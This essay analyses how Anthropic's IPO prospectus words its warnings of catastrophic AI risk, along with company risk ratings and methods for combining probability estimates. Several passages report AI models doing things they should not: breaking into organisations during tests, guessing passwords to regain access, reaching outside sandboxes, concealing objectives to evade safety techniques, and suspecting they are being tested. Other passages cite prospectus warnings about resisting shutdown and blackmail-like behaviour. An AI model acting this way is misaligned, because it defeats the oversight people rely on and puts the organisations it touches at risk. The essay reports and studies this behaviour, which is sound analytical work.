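Stating a probability would protect Anthropic less well than saying that a catastrophe "could" happen. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable under section 11 for stating an opinion it doesn't really hold, or for leaving out facts about the basis of an opinion that would change how a reasonable investor reads it. If Anthropic had written that it saw a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036, a buyer's lawyer would ask who made the estimate, how they made it, and why the chief executive had said 25% at a conference. "Could" raises none of these questions, because it is true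 at any probability above zero.

A company that warns investors a problem "could" happen may be liable if it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed quarterly reports that referred investors to its earlier general warnings about such problems but did not mention the flaw. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

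Anthropic was in a similar position. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It seems to have avoided Alphabet's mistake. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own.

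### The warning

The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to an Associated Press count published by Boston 25 News. Two sentences in that section mention the worst outcome.

In the sentence most newspapers quoted, Anthropic reports concerns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if they are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". Anthropic acknowledges that these concerns exist "within our organization", but doesn't quite present them as its own view.

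Anthropic itself asserted that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly", as the Los Angeles Times quoted it. Because of the condition at the end, someone who was sure that everyone would develop AI responsibly could agree with this sentence and still believe the risk was zero. Anthropic doesn't claim to be sure of that, and added that it tries to reduce the risks but "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". Prospectuses commonly use that phrase, and SEC staff have often objected to it because the danger is the harm itself, not the company's inability to promise to prevent it.

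According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This warning is more informative than either of the sentences about existential risk because the improvement in evasion has already occurred in existing products.

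Anthropic described the potential scale of harm most fully in its passage on insurance. It wrote that after a catastrophic AI incident, there might be no single insurer with enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, and that this was potentially true of "the insurance industry in the aggregate." Insurers normally base a premium on the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, but Anthropic's point doesn't depend on the probability. If a disaster causes $5 trillion of damage, insurers may be unable to pay whether its probability was 10% or 0.01%.

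It also concerns only disasters with survivors, since human extinction would leave no one to file a claim. Those are the disasters that matter financially to shareholders, because without insurance the company would have to pay claims from its own funds. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. That is more than 130 times the property damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's law, but less than 3% of $5 trillion.

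Nolan's headline also lists Amodei's reputation among the company's risk factors, beside human extinction and a dispute with the Pentagon. A chief executive's public warnings about his own industry can affect how customers and officials see his company. But Amodei's best-known statement, the 10% to 25% range, doesn't seem to be in the filing.

### No number, before or after the sale

None of the passages quoted in the press contains a probability of catastrophe. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the relevant parts closely and mentions none. This is strong evidence that Anthropic didn't give investors one, because an official estimate from the company of the chance of human extinction would have been widely reported.

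Anthropic did give investors a rough estimate of another uncertain quantity, its spending under contracts that set no definite amount. It expected to pay between $150 billion and $175 billion under these contracts, in addition to its fixed obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A prospectus can therefore include a range, but this one was based on signed contracts and the company's own plans, and accountants can later check it against the bills.

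Anthropic confidentially submitted the first draft of the filing to the SEC on 1 June and amended it five times before publishing it. A draft that Reuters saw in September already contained the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The same draft warned that models might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", and CBS News found both warnings in the October filing.

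Anthropic then amended the public version on 2, 10 and 17 November. The known changes are financial. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total commitments, nearly all for computing, rose from $895.4 billion in the first of these amendments to $900.9 billion in the second. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). AFP was still reporting the sentence about society when the company set its share price, in an article reposted as HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Nobody seems to have reported a change to either sentence on existential risk.

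SEC staff write to companies during the confidential stage, so they may have asked Anthropic for changes before October. The SEC publishes these letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters could show whether staff asked the company to say how likely a catastrophe was.

### Frank or evasive

The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) called the prospectus "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk". Reuters wrote of the September draft that few companies, if any, had ever suggested their product could lead to human extinction.

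Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and claimed a grand mission while trying to sound like a normal company.

His point about grammar fits the sentence about humanity, which reports a worry without committing the company to it. It fits the sentence about society less well, because "AI systems could pose" is in the active voice, though nobody in particular would be to blame there either. He is right that the mentions are brief. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for its mission of benefiting humanity, while the sentences on existential risk that reporters found would fit in one paragraph.

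The New York Times and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the prospectus is franker than other companies' prospectuses but milder than what Anthropic's own staff have written.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them properly. Mowshowitz also reports that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is based on superintelligence that comes out of this process. He links recursive self-improvement to extinction, but the passages of the prospectus that became public do not.

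David Hsu, who teaches management at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. He called this a matter of governance rather than an ordinary technology risk. Investors who thought the race was too fast couldn't outvote the founders.

### Whether "could" is enough when insiders say 10%

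Six weeks before the filing, The State of AI said existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". A prospectus would be different, because the company's officers and directors have to sign it and some of the world's largest banks back it. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had just published his estimate, which raised the question of whether the company could lawfully tell investors less than he had told the public.

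No court has decided this. A buyer who wanted to bring the case might argue as follows:

1. Anthropic told investors that AI "could" pose catastrophic risks.
2. Readers of a prospectus take "could" to mean that something is unlikely, because companies use the word about almost everything.
3. Amodei, who as chief executive had to sign the registration statement, had put the chance of a civilizational disaster at 10% to 25%.
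4. A reasonable investor would think the difference important.
5. So leaving out the estimate made the warning misleading.

Anthropic's easiest defense is that the estimates were public. Courts ask whether an omitted fact would have significantly altered the total mix of information available to investors. Newspapers had been repeating Amodei's range for three years and Hubinger's post for two months, often alongside the prospectus's warning, so a buyer in November 2026 would find it hard to claim surprise. This defense wouldn't cover a figure that executives discussed only in private, and Jacob Coxon has claimed that such private fears exist.

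Anthropic could also say that these are personal opinions about AI from any developer. In *Omnicare* the Supreme Court noted that reasonable investors know companies weigh conflicting views, so a company doesn't have to report every opposing opinion. By acknowledging concerns "within our organization", Anthropic at least told readers that some of its staff were worried.

There is a stranger objection to the buyer's case, which is that the chance of extinction makes almost no difference to which shares a person should buy. Let p be the chance that everyone dies, and let A and B be what two investments would pay on average if everyone survives. Both are worthless after extinction, so the comparison is

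(1 − p) × A against (1 − p) × B

and the larger of A and B wins whatever p is. If p rose from 1% to 25%, an investor might save less and spend more now, but would have no reason to switch from Anthropic to a company that makes shoes.

This reasoning holds only for extinction. A disaster that killed 50,000 people would probably do far more damage to Anthropic than to a shoe company, because of lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, even if a rival's model had caused it. A probability for that kind of disaster would therefore be more useful to investors than Hubinger's figure. Amodei's range is closer to what they need because it includes misuse and conflict, but he has never given separate figures for its parts.

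Time limits weaken the case further. Buyers must sue under section 11 within three years of the offering, which for this prospectus means by November 2029. Even if the risk Hubinger estimates were spread evenly over the years to 2036, about 70% of it would fall after that deadline.

The general warning is probably legally sufficient, at least for extinction. Anthropic named the danger, admitted that some of its own people worry about it, and sold the shares to a public that could easily look up the numbers. But the warning is a much less satisfactory account of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Someone who read only the prospectus would not guess that the chief executive who signed it had given a figure of one in four.

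### The quiet period

The Los Angeles Times columnist asked Anthropic about the prospectus, and the company declined to comment, citing the "quiet period". American law limits what a company can say while it is selling shares for the first time. Until the registration takes effect, it may make written offers only through its prospectus, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an unlawful offer. A company may keep releasing the factual business information it normally releases, but this exemption doesn't cover forecasts. Companies customarily remain cautious until 25 days after the offering, which in Anthropic's case meant 13 December.

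So in October, lawyers would have had good reason to stop a spokesman from discussing the odds of disaster. Some critics have accused AI companies of using frightening talk to make their products sound powerful, so even a warning that "we may all die" could be seen as a sales pitch.

The quiet period explains less about Amodei, who repeated his range in June, the month Anthropic submitted its draft, and discussed the danger on CNN in September. If the rules allowed those statements, he had some room to talk about the odds.

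### SpaceX, Alphabet and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its risk section was much shorter than Anthropic's, according to press counts.

| Filing | Pages of risk factors | Pages counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft (Reuters) | about 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, October filing (Associated Press) | 93 | 335 | 28% |
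| SpaceX (Reuters) | about 38 | 277 | 14% |

Length is a crude measure, because Anthropic used many of its pages to describe its unusual share structure and computing contracts, and long lists of risks are common anyway. The wording matters more. Reuters made its remark about human extinction after SpaceX had published its prospectus, so SpaceX's warnings probably didn't go as far as Anthropic's. If so, Musk's view hardly explains the difference, since his figure of about 10% or 20% is close to Amodei's range.

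Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, first warned in its annual report for 2018 that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges and damage its brands. In later reports, it added that unintended consequences of its AI tools could harm human rights, privacy and employment, and lead to lawsuits. The reports don't seem to mention extinction, although Google DeepMind researchers wrote in 2025 that severe harm from AGI could include existential risks.

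Alphabet described less of the danger than Anthropic did, although it had more legal freedom to describe it. As a listed company, Alphabet has the safe harbour that Anthropic lacked. Shareholders who sue over its annual report usually also have to prove that it meant to mislead them or was reckless, which makes their case much harder to win than a claim under section 11. A disaster that ended humanity would also end Alphabet's advertising business, though that business may make AI seem a smaller part of the investment.

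OpenAI has postponed its share sale and doesn't seem to have published a prospectus. When it files one, its lawyers will be able to copy Anthropic's wording. They will also know that California's attorney general is already using OpenAI's own warnings against the company in a lawsuit.

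## The risk ratings companies do publish

Anthropic told investors that AI "could" pose catastrophic risks. In the safety documents for its models, it also rates the risk with words such as "low" or "very low". These ratings seem to be the closest any of the three companies has come to publishing a probability of its own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives a typical rating. It puts the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models lead to significantly harmful outcomes at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The rating covers actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". A model could do that without hurting anyone, for example by quietly undermining safety research that people will later depend on. The rating therefore describes a different event from a p(doom) figure,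 and that event could happen without a catastrophe following.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had the same rating, and it did better than earlier models on most alignment tests. In tests of whether a model can do something harmful without a monitor noticing, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. When staff used Opus 5 inside the company, it occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions. An early version that had accidentally lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the model did these things to finish its task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

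Such attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. This figure, the only percentage near the rating, measures how often a known kind of misbehaviour occurred, but readers could easily mistake it for the risk itself. If staff had generated 100 million responses, there could have been almost 10,000 attempts. The rating depends on how likely it is that one of them, or something the monitors missed, does lasting damage.

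### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic started rating misalignment risk in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but "not fully negligible". The rating stayed at "very low" for nine months, although Anthropic said the risk was rising. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

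Anthropic changed the rating in a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the company wrote that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those disclosures presumably include Anthropic's own disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations.

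The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so the higher rating applied to models the company had already called very low risk. Anthropic had learned something new about the models, which hadn't themselves changed. The rating is therefore like a degree of belief, which should also change with new evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the rating at "low" and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. The newest rating, for Mythos 5.2, is also "low", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November along with Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards.

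| Date | Models | Misalignment risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Bowman and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
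| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | Anthropic |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low | Help Net Security |

The scale has so few steps that large changes in behavior can leave a rating the same. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.1 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, but both models are rated "low". Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent models that it was being tested, and may have behaved better partly for that reason.

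The company also rates the risk that people use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. The Opus 5 card called this risk "low but still not negligible", given protections such as filters that check conversations in real time. Three weeks later the company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, The Next Web reported. This doesn't prove the rating wrong, but the rating is reliable only if the company knows whether its safeguards are running. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose.

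### How much a word is worth

In the August report, Anthropic based its misalignment rating on eight claims, most of which use words for probability or degree. One is that a model with severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from such a model is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The chance of harm by this route is the chance that such a model exists multiplied by the chance that the defences fail.

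Some institutions publish a key for this kind of language. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 0–10%. American intelligence agencies use the same words for 5–20%. Suppose, for illustration, that "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance that the defences work. On the intelligence agencies' scale, the chance of such a model existing and getting past the defences would be

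0.05 × 0.4 = 2% at the low end, and 0.20 × 0.4 = 8% at the high end.

Few people would call an 8% chance of catastrophe low. Anthropic probably means a much smaller chance, but it doesn't seem to give a scale like this for its ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million.

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the ratings but criticised how the company reached them. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company can't have that evidence before it releases a new model.

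METR staff also examined the misalignment part of the August report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), they worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

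Mowshowitz complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the scores go up, and the company then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. He tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low. He wanted to know what test results on biological weapons and cyberattacks would have led Anthropic to decide that the model had crossed its next threshold.

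He could argue much more precisely about AI research, because Anthropic sets a numerical threshold there, a doubling in the speed of AI progress due to AI. He reported that the company's estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times the earlier speed, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations came out at 2 or more. He concluded that Anthropic couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar view of the models Anthropic had in July, agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low but finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

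thezvi reported that Anthropic updated its prospectus the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, telling investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. So at least one of its November amendments went beyond the financial figures. Critics could check the company's conclusion against a threshold of 2, which they can't do with a rating of "low".

### OpenAI's High and Critical

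OpenAI used to publish risk scores too. In 2024, under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it rated GPT-4o "medium" risk overall because of its ability to persuade people, and "low" in the other categories. In 2025 it replaced those scores with High and Critical levels, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards are applied.

A model is rated High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

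OpenAI's "High" label describes a model's capabilities, not its overall risk, so a High model with excellent safeguards could be less dangerous than a slightly weaker model with none. OpenAI has also used the label as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind's model cards similarly report whether a model has reached one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, not how likely a disaster is.

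### Numbers for the size of the harm

The large, specific numbers in the frameworks define how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic. Anthropic's original 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, almost the same figures as in OpenAI's framework. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defined several thresholds by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on both size and probability, but the company doesn't seem to have given a figure for either.

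Such a minimum works like the definition of a major earthquake as one of at least magnitude 7. The definition settles which earthquakes count, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen. Two companies could both set the minimum at 1,000 deaths while one puts the chance of such an event at 10% and the other at one in ten million.

The minimum harm a definition counts affects what a rating means. A disaster that kills 1,000 people also passes California's threshold of more than 50 casualties, but many smaller accidents pass only California's. The same model could therefore honestly be rated "very low" risk under OpenAI's definition of harm and "low" under California's.

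### Why "very low" and 25% can both be sincere

In June 2026 Amodei repeated his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that civilization collapses, while Anthropic was rating its own misalignment risk as very low. The two statements are compatible because they differ in scope. The rating covers misalignment in Anthropic's present models, until the company next updates it. Amodei's estimate covers every developer, systems that don't exist yet, and dangers such as misuse and war.

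Small risks also add up. In the following invented example, every new model from any company has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. If r is the risk per release, the total risk over 1,000 releases is

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰

Ten companies that each released ten models a year would reach 1,000 releases in ten years. If each release carried an independent 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over those releases would be 9.5%. At 0.1% per release, it would be 63%. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% corresponds to a risk of about 0.01% to 0.03% per release, which a company could reasonably call "very low".

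Real releases aren't independent, because companies train successive models in similar ways and a flaw in one is probably in others. This correlation lowers the total risk. In the extreme case, where either all 1,000 models cause a catastrophe or none does, the total is only 0.01%. But later models will also be more capable, so they may be riskier. If the risk were 0.01% for each of the first 900 releases and 0.1% for each of the last 100, the total would be about 17%, and more than half of it would come from the last 100.

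So Amodei can consistently believe both. But a reassuring rating for each model doesn't show that the industry is safe. If people would accept at most a 1% total risk over 1,000 releases, each release would have to stay below about 0.001%. Nobody can check whether "very low" meets that limit.

### Calls for a numerical limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, examines such limits. It distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. In its example of a risk threshold, a model must not increase, by more than a certain number of percentage points, the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

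The 2024 paper "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people care about abilities such as hacking only for the harm they could lead to. But risk is much harder to measure reliably. The paper therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It also argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should count for more if risk estimates improve.

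This compromise would reveal reasoning that companies now keep private. OpenAI, for example, would have to say how much risk it had in mind when it set the threshold for High.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants companies to go further. In May 2025 he told *The Guardian* that companies building superintelligence "have to calculate the percentage" chance of losing control of it, and that feeling good about it isn't enough. He called this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled approving the first nuclear test after the odds of a runaway reaction were calculated at slightly less than one in three million.

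In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three co-authors tried to show how such a calculation could begin. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games and measured skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91% of the possible game points. When the supervisor was 400 Elo points weaker, oversight worked 52% of the time in debates and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. Tegmark has put the Compton constant above 90%, but reaching that figure from a few games between language models requires a large extrapolation. The method is still useful, because others can repeat the games and dispute the assumptions.

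The institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+ overall or a D for existential safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said he wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. Instead, he said, they admit that it could be "one in ten, one in five, even one in three". Executives and researchers have given figures like these as personal opinions, but their companies have made no such admission.

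### Why reactors and aircraft can have one

Russell compared his limit to regulators' safety goals for nuclear reactors. The usual American goal is at most one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and most such accidents would kill nobody outside the plant. Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter, which is reasonable for a disaster that could kill everyone.

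Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets its goal because they can break an accident down into steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, both backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore cooling in time in one case in ten. The yearly chance of damage from this sequence is

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000.

These numbers are invented, but real plants have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. The engineers add up thousands of sequences like this one. Aircraft designers do something similar to show that their planes meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An airliner can meet it because several independent systems do the same job. Three hydraulic systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

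Even these calculations can go wrong. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the failures were not independent. More than 100 people died. Nuclear power stations worldwide have had five major core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000. That is worse than the American goal, although four of the five were outside the United States. But regulators were able to learn from those accidents and changed their rules.

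AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check a calculation against. Testing is also harder because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is in a test, and Help Net Security reported that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic found that the model reached outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, but it has no accepted way to convert that percentage into the probability of a disaster.

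## Whether a company can have a probability of its own

The three companies publish no probability of catastrophe, possibly because they have no sound figure to publish. A company may not be the kind of thing that can hold a degree of belief, or its people may disagree so much, and know so little, that no figure could fairly be called the company's own.

### How a reasonable group can contradict itself

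Groups hold views in an ordinary sense. Courts find people liable, and Anthropic rates the risk from its own models as "low". It is harder to say what a group thinks when its members disagree about several connected questions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three judges deciding a contract case. The law makes the defendant liable only if the contract was valid and he breached it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach, another sees a breach but thinks the contract was invalid, and the third thinks it was valid and breached. Two of the three judges therefore think the contract was valid, two think he breached it, and two think he isn't liable.

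The same thing could happen to three invented executives at an AI company:

| | Superintelligence will exist by 2040 | Nobody will know how to control it by then | So in 2040 there will be superintelligence that nobody can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of products | Yes | No | No |
| Head of policy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive's views are consistent, but if the company published the majority view on every question, it would accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

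List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee the group a complete, consistent set of answers if the rule must work whatever consistent views the members hold, give every member the same weight and treat every question alike.

Their theorem is about yes-or-no judgments, and they set degrees of belief aside. Probabilities cause similar trouble, though. Imagine a company with two founders. One thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does. The other thinks the chances are 10% and 90%. Both put the overall risk at 9%. If the company averages their answers to each question and then multiplies, it gets

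0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

which is nearly three times what either founder believes. The company could average the two totals and get 9%, but then it couldn't also publish the two average answers, because they don't multiply to 9%.

Real groups cope by giving up one of the conditions, and companies mostly give up equal weight for members' views. List and Pettit note that directors implicitly have the authority to keep a corporation's views consistent, and that shareholders can revolt if they dislike the result. Anthropic's board could adopt a probability as it adopts a strategy, and the number would be Anthropic's even if half the staff thought it was wrong. So a company can have a probability of its own, but the number may be a poor guide to what most people there believe.

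A group can also decide on the premises first and accept whatever follows. Anthropic could put weights on its three scenarios and calculate the total. But people disagree about which questions to treat as premises. One executive might reason from the premises to a high risk, while another starts out confident that AI won't destroy humanity and concludes that one of the premises must be false.

A group can also avoid contradicting itself by endorsing only claims that a very large majority of its members support. List and Pettit explain that for k connected questions, the majority must be more than (k − 1)/k. For the three questions in the table, that is more than two thirds, so all three executives would have to agree. For 20 questions, it is more than 95%. List and Pettit doubted that a group could usually get anything done this way, but the approach fits the companies' warnings rather well.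 Almost everyone at Anthropic could accept that AI "could" pose existential risks, whereas Chris Olah wouldn't give an "official organizational probability distribution" over the company's scenarios.

### Five leaders and three answers

A company that wanted one figure for all its leaders would have to choose a way of combining theirs. In an invented case, five leaders agree on the event and the time span but put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

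The mean of the five is 13.2%. The median, the middle estimate, is 5%. Forecasters often prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p), so 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes about 0.111. The company multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability:

(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0358

0.0358 / 1.0358 ≈ 3.5%

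The highest answer is almost four times the lowest, though nobody has changed their mind. The table shows what happens when one leader does.

| Method | Original five | The 50% becomes 90% | The 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried leader's estimate and barely changes if another leader says one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred thousand. It is the right choice if one of the five is correct and the company has no idea which. The geometric mean depends on the ratios between estimates, so it treats 1% as roughly halfway between 0.1% and 10%. That makes sense if all five are making rough guesses at the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But if any leader says exactly zero, the geometric mean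 is zero, whatever the others say. The median stays the same however far the highest and lowest estimates are from the rest.

If the board had agreed to pause whenever the risk passed 10%, the mean would require a pause and the other two methods would not. A company that picked its method after seeing the estimates would in effect be choosing the result.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and admitted that this was a very radical claim in a contest that used a range of 7% to 35%. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when someone combines conditional probabilities that could each be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Commenters on the forum version objected to using geometric means by default, and Bates conceded that there was a reasonable case for simple means too.

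### The case against using the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimates are nearly worthless. If so, a better method of combining them would help little. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argue that nobody can justify a particular figure for AI risk to a sceptic. To do that, a forecaster would need past cases, a theory or a good record.

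Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have tried comparing the danger from AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths that AI has already caused. Extending that trend would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

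Asteroids are an exception because theory helps researchers estimate the risk. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the large ones nobody has seen. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. Nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of AI companies and governments.

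That leaves judgment, and experts' judgments differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and collected predictions from subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. After the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of them ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less.

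Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record can't show who is right about very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as

1 / ε⁴ under a logarithmic score, or 1 / ε⁶ under a squared-error score

where ε is the 1% floor. That comes to about a hundred million forecasts and a trillion. Their setup makes the problem look worse than it has to be. If both forecasters answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would do under the logarithmic score. But nobody answers 100,000 questions, so their conclusion stands.

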